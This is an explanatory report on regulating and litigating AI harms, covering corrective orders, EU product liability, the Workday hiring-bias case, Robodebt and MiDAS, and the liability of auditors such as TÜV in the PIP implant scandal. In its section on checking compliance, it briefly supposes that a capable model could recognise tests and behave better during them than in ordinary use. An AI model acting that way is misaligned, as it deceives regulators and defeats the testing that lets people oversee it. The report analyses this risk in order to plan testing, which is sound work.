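Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and in 2024 the FTC obtained a consent order that banned it from offering the service. The FTC set this order aside on 22 December 2025, arguing that the law doesn't let it condemn a product merely because some people might misuse it (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

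The decision also followed a change of leadership. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, had voted against the Rytr case as a commissioner. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was the first the FTC set aside under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*.

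The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. The FTC could still have issued most of its earlier deletion orders under this policy, because Everalbum allegedly broke its promises to users, WW allegedly broke a statute, and Rite Aid's customers suffered actual harm. But the policy would make it hard for a regulator to act against a dangerous AI system before it had hurt anyone.

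### Checking that a company has obeyed

Regulators can enforce an order to correct an AI system only as far as they can check the result. Restriction, which limits who may use a system or for what purpose, can be hard to check even though it seems a mild measure. Suppose an authority allows the hiring tool to search résumés but not to rank applicants. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, officials can try the forbidden function and inspect the usage logs. But an employer might export the search results and treat their order as a ranking. The developer's logs wouldn't show this, so the authority would have to inspect employers too.

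Retraining lets customers keep a useful product, but the regulator must test whether the new version has the same fault. For the age gap, officials could submit a thousand pairs of invented résumés that differ only in signs of age and compare the scores. Developers shouldn't know the test cases in advance, or they could train the tool to pass them. Officials would also have to repeat the tests for sex and race, because fixing the age gap can introduce bias in those areas.

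Rare faults are much harder to rule out than common ones. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 independent tests have a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Officials would need about 3,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, a capable model might recognise the tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use.

Suspension is the easiest order to check when a developer runs the system on its own servers, since officials can try to log in. It is also the quickest way to stop a harm that nobody yet understands. But customers may depend on the system. A supermarket chain can go back to human recruiters within days, but a hospital that has built its emergency triage around an AI system may have no staff to replace it, and a sudden shutdown could hurt more patients than the fault did. The regulator could instead order the developer to restore an earlier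 version, or stop new sales and let current hospitals keep using the system for some months under closer supervision. Each hospital that adopts the product makes a threat to shut it down less believable, which gives the developer more bargaining power.

Deletion is harder to check than suspension. A model is a set of files that an employee can copy in minutes, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. Regulators usually have to rely on a company's sworn statement, backed by storage records and the risk that a former employee will report a lie. They also have to define what the company must delete. A company might train a second model on the outputs of an illegal one, then delete the first and keep much of that model's ability. The FTC's order against Everalbum covered models developed from users' photos, and a company could argue that this wording excludes such a successor.

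Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can make the developer stop distributing them and ask hosting sites to remove them, but a recall can't stop people who have already downloaded the files from running them offline. In the EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, the European Parliament and Council make some allowance for this. They require developers to correct observed misuse with measures that are reasonable given how the developers distributed the system, and they mention open-source releases as an example. So for open models, regulators have to rely much more on safeguards before release and on action against people who misuse them.

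An outside monitor is a person or firm that checks over months or years whether a company is obeying an order. Monitors are most useful for faults that can return. A monitor who received the hiring tool's selection rates every month would probably have noticed the effect of the new résumé template by October. The AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise the systems it is responsible for, and it can recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules.

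A monitor can see only what the order gives it access to, and may see it too late to act. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so monthly visits would have been too infrequent to stop it. For that kind of risk, a monitor would need live access to the company's own alerts and the authority to have a test stopped.

Rite Aid's history also suggests that independent monitoring can fail to keep a company in compliance. The 2010 order required the company to have an independent professional audit its data security every two years for 20 years. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had broken that order, partly by failing to supervise its suppliers properly. The new settlement again required independent assessments.

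## How can people harmed by an AI system obtain compensation?

Corrective orders and fines don't pay anyone whom an AI system has already harmed. To get compensation, victims usually have to sue.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant normally has to show that the defendant was at fault or its product was defective, that this caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind of loss the law compensates.

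Suppose a hospital uses AI software to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. The software gives a woman having a heart attack a low priority. She waits five hours and suffers permanent heart damage.

She can easily prove her loss, but proving a defect is much harder. Every method of ranking patients makes mistakes, so one bad ranking doesn't show that the software is unsafe. She would need to know how often it misses heart attacks, whether it misses them more often in women, and what the developer's tests found, but the developer holds those records. To prove causation, she must show that a sound system would have ranked her higher and that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage to her heart. The developer can argue that a nurse saw her and could have overruled the software.

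Rejected job applicants have a different problem proving causation. Say 100 people over fifty apply for jobs, and a fair tool would have given 20 of them interviews. The biased tool gives interviews to only 10 of those 20. Ten of the 90 rejected applicants therefore lost an interview because of the bias, but nobody can tell which ten. Each can show only an 11% chance (10 ÷ 90) that the bias made the difference, and civil courts in many countries require more than 50%. The group can prove its loss far more easily than any member can. American courts sometimes calculate a group's lost pay and divide it among the members, so the applicants' chances of compensation depend heavily on whether they may sue together.

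All of this assumes the victim suspects that software was involved. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, warns that "proof, or even recognition" of harm by an AI system can be hard to obtain. Harm is harder to recognize for a rejected applicant, who may have received only an email, than for a patient who knows she had a heart attack.

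### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union has made some of this easier to prove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives a start one day later, which the EU has since corrected.)

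The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on the developer's own servers, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's software under its own brand is also liable, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer. The directive does not include auditors among the liable parties, so a claim against an auditor needs another legal basis.

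A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable failure in the instructions. If it designs a system that can develop unexpected behaviour, it also remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives her several kinds of help.

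The first is disclosure. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the software's error rates for women. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the developer to present technical evidence in a form she can understand. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

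The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. An official finding that a company breached such a requirement can therefore help victims get compensation, even if the regulator never imposes a fine. The requirement has to come from EU or national law, so breaking a voluntary promise probably isn't enough. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will be an obvious basis for this presumption once they apply. Until then, the patient would have to rely on older rules, such as the general rules for medical devices.

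A third way to obtain the presumption is to show an obvious malfunction. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Software that gave every patient the same score might qualify, but a single wrong ranking almost certainly would not.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. This lower standard helps most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty. It may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that their version is more likely than not.

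The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Proving that the developer didn't know about the defect isn't enough. This "development risk" defence could matter a great deal for AI, since a developer might argue that no known test would have revealed the fault. Member states may restrict the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive does not list passing an audit as a defence.

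Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after they sold the product. The directive removes that defence for software the manufacturer still controls, including updates. A developer that introduces a fault in a June update can't defend itself by showing that the version it sold in March was sound. Software also counts as a new product once an update or continuous learning changes it substantially, so software sold before December 2026 can later come under the new rules.

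Neither a contract nor a national law can cap what the developer owes an injured person. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Member states have to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. A victim generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so if her country is late, she has to use its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as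 far as they can.

### Harms the directive leaves out

The patient can use the new rules, but the rejected applicants can't, because discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but the directive doesn't make it pay for money the agent loses.

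Businesses can't claim under the directive either, because it protects only natural persons. Hugging Face would have to use another law to claim for the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anyone hurt by a model that its developer had neither placed on the market nor put into service would also have to use another law, so the directive may exclude many accidents during testing.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers, for any harm that national law already compensated, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Once a claimant had established a relevant breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach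 had influenced the system's output, if this was reasonably likely.

Under the proposal, a claimant would still have had to establish fault and show that the output caused the harm. The proposal would not have enabled a court to identify which ten of the 90 rejected applicants had lost an interview.

Under EU law, once a rejected job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But those facts are hard to find. In the *Meister* case in 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what basis. A court could only take into account the employer's refusal to give any information. For victims of biased software, the most valuable part of the abandoned AI Liability Directive was probably the power it would have given courts to order disclosure.

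The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it came up again in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said it should cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

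Kokalari makes a reasonable case against more safety duties but doesn't address compensation. The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation. Some support for new liability rules has also come from the industry. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

### How Derek Mobley sued a software vendor

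In the United States, the leading case on biased hiring software concerns Workday, a company whose platform employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Another job he was rejected for allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that employer.

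Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. US employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither because it only supplied software. A judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it.

The revised complaint partly succeeded. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) pointed out that the statutes' definition of an employer includes an employer's "any agent". If employers hand over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable as their agent, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. The argument would not cover software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria, but Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

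At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. This is a persuasive reason for her reading, because a vendor often knows much more than its customers about how its tool works.

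Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. She kept the claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history in a database of civil rights lawsuits, Lin thought that the number of rejections, their timing and the alleged bias in Workday's training data made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. That was enough on causation at this stage, but Mobley still has to prove his allegations, which a judge assumes are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss.

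In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim as a collective. In June 2026, she let further claims go ahead. One alleges that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Lin also held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

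More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people in the group. Each customer decides whether to switch the features on, and recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

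Workday also points out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for Workday because most applications fail whether or not the employer uses AI, so both groups of employers would produce many rejections even if the tool was biased. A useful comparison would test whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones where the features were on, but that is impossible without ages in the data. Workday's argument that many plaintiffs may never have been scored is stronger. Sellers cites court filings that report about 1.1 billion rejections through Workday's software, but its AI did not necessarily make those decisions.

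Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she rules for Workday, thousands of people would have to pursue small claims alone, and most would probably give up. Even if the plaintiffs win, they face obstacles. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. People who win disparate impact claims over race or sex can generally recover lost pay but not damages for distress. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

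### Robodebt and MiDAS

The best evidence about compensating very large groups comes from two cases in which governments used automated systems to falsely accuse people of owing money. The main error in each was simple arithmetic, so the harm did not depend on AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

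Michigan's MiDAS system, which handled unemployment benefits, made a similar mistake by spreading people's earnings across weeks in which they hadn't worked. It also accused them of fraud, often without human review, and sent questions to online accounts that many no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong.

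| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|
| In use | July 2015 to November 2019 | Automated fraud findings from October 2013 to 2015 |
| People wrongly pursued | About 433,000 | About 40,000 |
| Time from launch to a compensation settlement | Five years for the first, ten for the second | Nine years |
| Money returned | About A$751 million | About US$21 million |
| Compensation agreed | A$112 million, then A$475 million | US$20 million, for about 3,000 people |
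| Who paid | The Australian government | The state of Michigan |

Officials had early warnings about Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government kept using averaging and didn't appeal, which would have risked a binding precedent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme that year but didn't call it unlawful. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The government didn't concede in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

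Evidence also greatly affected how much people received. When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy saw little proof that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, then uncovered much more. The victims' lawyers used its findings to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

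In Michigan, people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused sued in 2015, but the state argued for years that they had sued too late and couldn't claim damages from it. The state's Supreme Court allowed the claim in July 2022, and the parties settled three months later. The settlement averaged over $6,000 per person before legal fees and covered fewer than a tenth of those wrongly accused.

In both cases taxpayers, including some of the victims, bore the cost. The victims had a big advantage over job applicants because each had received a demand for money and the government had a record of who had paid what. Australia could therefore refund people without asking each of them to prove a claim. A hiring software company also has records of everyone its tool has scored, but most of those people will never find out unless a law or a court makes the company contact them.

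### Compensation funds and compulsory insurance

A compensation fund pays victims without anyone having to be found at fault. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a small tax on each dose. If someone develops an injury on the fund's list within a set time after vaccination, its administrators presume that the vaccine caused it. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

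An AI fund could pay the heart patient in months, while a lawsuit might take years, and the fund would still have money if the developer went bankrupt. But deciding who qualifies would be difficult. Doctors have studied vaccine injuries for decades, but there is no comparable table of injuries for AI, and AI systems change much faster than vaccines. Requiring detailed proof from each victim would make the fund about as slow as a court, while requiring very little would mean paying many people whom AI hadn't harmed.

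A fund may also weaken developers' incentive to be careful, because if they all pay the same levy, a reckless developer pays no more than a careful one. Lawsuits can make the company that caused the harm pay for it and force it to disclose documents that regulators never saw. A fund could preserve some of the incentive by recovering its payments from developers that were at fault.

Compulsory insurance would bar developers from selling an AI system without cover for the harm it might cause. The European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI in 2020, with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal and promised only to reconsider it later. The main argument for compulsory insurance is that small developers could not otherwise pay a large award. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect systems and charge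 risky companies more.

Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally liable, so it wouldn't help a victim who can't prove a defect or causation. Insurers would also struggle to set prices, because they have few past claims to learn from and many losses could occur at once. A fault in one AI model could affect a thousand hospitals on the same morning. The American nuclear industry faces a similar problem. Each large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at roughly that level, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for further compensation.

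Drivers in the EU must have motor insurance, and each country also has a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A similar combination could help victims of an AI agent whose operator nobody can trace. The Product Liability Directive already allows part of this by letting member states set up schemes to pay people injured by defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. The European Parliament and Council did not require any country to set up such schemes, and preferred that taxpayers not fund them.

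## Can an auditor be sued for harm it failed to find?

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI auditor must pay for harm it missed, and the EU's new liability rules for software do not cover auditors. Judges will probably start from older cases about accountants, product endorsements and medical devices. Their outcomes depended largely on who was suing and whether they had lost money or been physically injured.

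### Claims by the client

The company that hired the auditor has the simplest claim. If the developer of the hiring tool paid for an age test and the auditor skipped it, the auditor broke the contract. Professionals also generally have a legal duty to take reasonable care, even if it isn't in the contract.

But the contract often limits what the client can recover, for example to the audit fee. Courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, unless the auditor was dishonest or, in many places, grossly negligent. An auditor who charged $50,000 might then owe no more than that, even if the developer lost a customer worth $5 million.

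A developer that gave its auditor doctored test results would have an even weaker claim. In *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010), New York's highest court held that a company whose managers committed fraud generally can't recover from an auditor that failed to catch it, because the managers' fraud counts as the company's own. Some other states make exceptions to protect innocent shareholders or creditors.

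### People who relied on the report

In 1924, the accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern, a New York rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had entered $706,843 of invented sales in the ledger, and the auditors apparently never checked the entry against the underlying records. Relying on the certificate, a finance company called Ultramares lent Stern money and lost it when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 from the auditors.

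In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court overturned the award. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit careless. The auditors knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders, since they had supplied 32 numbered copies, but they didn't know which lenders would see it or how much they would lend. Cardozo feared that one slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

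He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify their weight and give the buyer a copy of the certificate. The certificate was wrong, so the buyer overpaid. The weighers had to compensate the buyer because the whole purpose of their work was to inform that buyer.

Cardozo still allowed lenders to sue auditors for fraud. An auditor commits fraud if it certifies something as a known fact without knowing it, or gives an opinion it doesn't genuinely believe, and gross negligence can be evidence of fraud. He sent the fraud claim against Touche, Niven back for a new trial. An AI auditor who reports having tested a tool for age bias, but never ran the test, could therefore owe money to many more people than one who ran a poor test.

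Britain's House of Lords took a similar position in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in another company, Fidelity, and then taken it over. It said it had relied on accounts that the auditors, Touche Ross, had checked carelessly. The judges held that the maker of a careless statement is liable for financial loss only to a known recipient who relied on it for a specific purpose that the maker knew about. Parliament required company audits to help shareholders exercise their rights at general meetings, not to help them pick investments. Caparo therefore lost, even though it was already a shareholder when it bought most of the shares.

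Many American courts now use section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law. Under this section, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for other people's business decisions is liable for money they lose by justifiably relying on it. The claimant must belong to a limited group that the auditor intended to guide, or knew its client intended to guide. The loss must also come from the kind of transaction the auditor had in mind, or a very similar one.

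This rule is a little more generous than the one in *Ultramares* because the auditor doesn't need to know the reader's name, but it still leaves out most readers. In a Massachusetts case that appears in *Economic Harm*, part of an online Harvard casebook, the court refused to protect every foreseeable user of an inaccurate audit, partly because the client controls who sees the report.

Suppose the hiring tool's developer tells the auditor that three supermarket chains will use the report to decide whether to buy the tool. Those chains probably belong to the limited group. If the developer instead posts the report online and 500 employers rely on it, those employers probably don't.

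Section 552 has a broader rule for people under a public duty to give information. They owe care to everyone the duty is meant to protect, in the transactions it is meant to cover. A claimant might use this rule against the auditors that Illinois will require frontier developers to hire from 2028. The auditors could reply that the act places the main duties on the developer, and *Caparo* shows how narrowly judges can read the purpose of a compulsory audit. Legislators could avoid this argument by stating who an audit is meant to protect.

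### People who suffered a physical injury

Courts are much more willing to hold a careless inspector liable for physical injury than for financial loss. In March 1966, a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. Its publisher, Hearst, charged companies for advertisements and for the use of the seal. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones".

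Ault (1969) held in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* that Hearst had used its reputation to promote the shoes and so owed ordinary care to buyers who relied on its seal. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but Ault rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as an independent party with special knowledge. The seal's promise to replace or refund defective products did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

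The court refused to impose strict liability. It reasoned that Hearst had at most claimed to have examined samples, so it shouldn't be liable for a manufacturing defect in one pair of shoes. Hanberry still had to prove her allegations. Her case has had limited influence on magazines. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a similar claim and noted that Hanberry's was the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for an advertised product.

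Ault's distinction between a bad design and a single bad pair of shoes is hard to apply to AI. Every copy of a model is the same, so a fault in the version the auditor tested resembles a design fault. But customers change settings and developers release updates, which can create faults the auditor had no chance to see.

The claim in *Hanberry* also requires a physical injury. The law firm Severson describes a later case over an allegedly false certificate that chickens had been raised humanely. The claimant couldn't use the *Hanberry* rule because they had suffered no physical injury.

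An injured person who never saw the audit can turn to section 324A of the same Restatement. It covers anyone who agrees to do work for someone else, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect third parties. If they do it carelessly and a third party suffers physical harm as a result, they are liable in any of these situations:

- their carelessness increased the risk of harm
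- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the third party
- the harm happened because the client or the third party relied on their work.

The woman whose heart attack the hospital's software missed could use the last of these if the hospital relied on the audit and cancelled its own checks. She wouldn't have to show she had heard of the auditor. In 1967, a federal court in Delaware relied on section 324A to let a claim proceed against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved a fire extinguisher that later exploded.

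English judges have also distinguished injuries from financial losses. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger who was hurt when it crashed.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The most important case about a certifier concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with unapproved silicone. It sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. The implants affected about 400,000 women, mostly in Latin America.

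European law required PIP to use a notified body, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, it also approved the implants' design, which specified a medical gel from a supplier called Nusil. TÜV did not certify that each implant matched the design.

Around 2002, PIP began to replace the approved Nusil gel with a cheaper industrial one. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never physically inspected the implants or audited PIP's business records. PIP's staff prepared for the visits by switching production back to the Nusil gel and hiding the industrial gel. The French regulator discovered the fraud in a two-day inspection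 in March 2010.

PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that PIP's liability insurer could limit cover to people in France (DW, *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*). That left TÜV as one of the few solvent companies the victims could sue.

### Why German and French courts disagreed

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. The first court dismissed her claim partly because she hadn't shown that her implants contained industrial gel. The case reached Germany's highest civil court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

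In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

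Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court, the BGH. In *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the court accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV had no warning signs before her operation. The implants' place in the highest risk class did not count as a warning sign. Her lawyers also cited reports of earlier concerns about PIP, but raised some of this evidence too late for the judges to consider.

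A second German case went better for patients. A health insurer sued TÜV for the €50,287 cost of operations on 26 women, and the lower courts rejected the claim without examining whether TÜV had been careless. The BGH's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020) sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg. The judges ruled out a claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP, partly because nothing suggested that TÜV's work had led the women to choose their implants. But they held that a notified body could still owe patients damages for breaking rules meant to protect them, though patients would have to prove the breach.

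French courts changed their minds several times.

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable; €3,400 in provisional payments for each of about 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Cancelled the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in a separate case | Liable; €3,000 in provisional payments for each of 13,456 women |
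| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006; provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | At fault; Lyon appeal court to decide the remaining questions |

The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, applied the same test as the German judges to different facts. French criminal investigators had established that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had told the investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps of such an audit, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004. The court held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit, and accepted that the visit would have exposed the fraud.

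TÜV objected that spotting the mismatch was harder than it seems. Its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among PIP's many materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said they would have done this only if they already suspected something. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a modest shortfall, but much less so for a year in which PIP bought none of the gel.

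How well PIP hid its fraud also matters. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen wrote that PIP had falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought enough medical gel. The French courts found that PIP had deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the database but left the Nusil records intact. If the courts are right, an auditor could have discovered the problem without detecting any forgery.

The European court's rule is partly circular, because notified bodies had to examine business records only if they saw a warning sign, and in this case the clearest warning sign was in the records. The French courts avoided this problem because TÜV had chosen to check PIP's purchasing. Perversely, a certifier that had never checked purchasing might have had a better defence. The EU has since reduced the problem by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices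 at least once every five years.

### What the women have received

The first payments went back and forth as the court rulings changed. TÜV had paid €5.8 million by the time the appeal court cleared it in 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015).

Many women also struggled to prove which implants they had. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence turned away 6,205 claimants because their documents did not show that they had the certified model, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). The other 13,456 each received €3,000 towards compensation for anxiety, about €40 million in total, and the court ordered medical examinations to work out the rest of their compensation.

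In February 2023, the same court ordered TÜV to pay a further 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each. The average was €16,555, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). If all 13,456 women received that much, TÜV would owe about €223 million, though 13 awards are too few for a reliable estimate.

The Cour de cassation's May 2023 rulings made the finding of fault against TÜV final but reopened the question of which women it has to compensate. The Aix court had held TÜV liable for implants going back to April 2001, before the fraud began. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) had held it liable only for a limited period, so hundreds of women received nothing. The Cour de cassation rejected both periods and sent the cases to Lyon. Thousands of medical examinations were still under way then, 13 years after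 the French regulator discovered the fraud.

TÜV's lawyer complained that the court was pursuing a company that had validated industrial processes, even though PIP had committed the fraud. A French court had convicted PIP's founder of offences that included defrauding TÜV. PIP's fraud is a decent argument for making TÜV pay less than PIP, but PIP could not pay anything.

### Why the claim over Rana Plaza failed

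In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The Canadian retailer Loblaw sold clothes from one of the factories and had hired Bureau Veritas, a French inspection company, to do "social audits" there. The audits covered working conditions but not the building's structure.

Survivors and relatives of the dead sued both companies in Ontario in *Das v. George Weston Limited*. A judge dismissed the case in 2017, Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal. The courts applied the law of Bangladesh, under which most of the claims were filed too late. They also held that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty to check whether the building was safe, because it had agreed to do only a limited audit for Loblaw.

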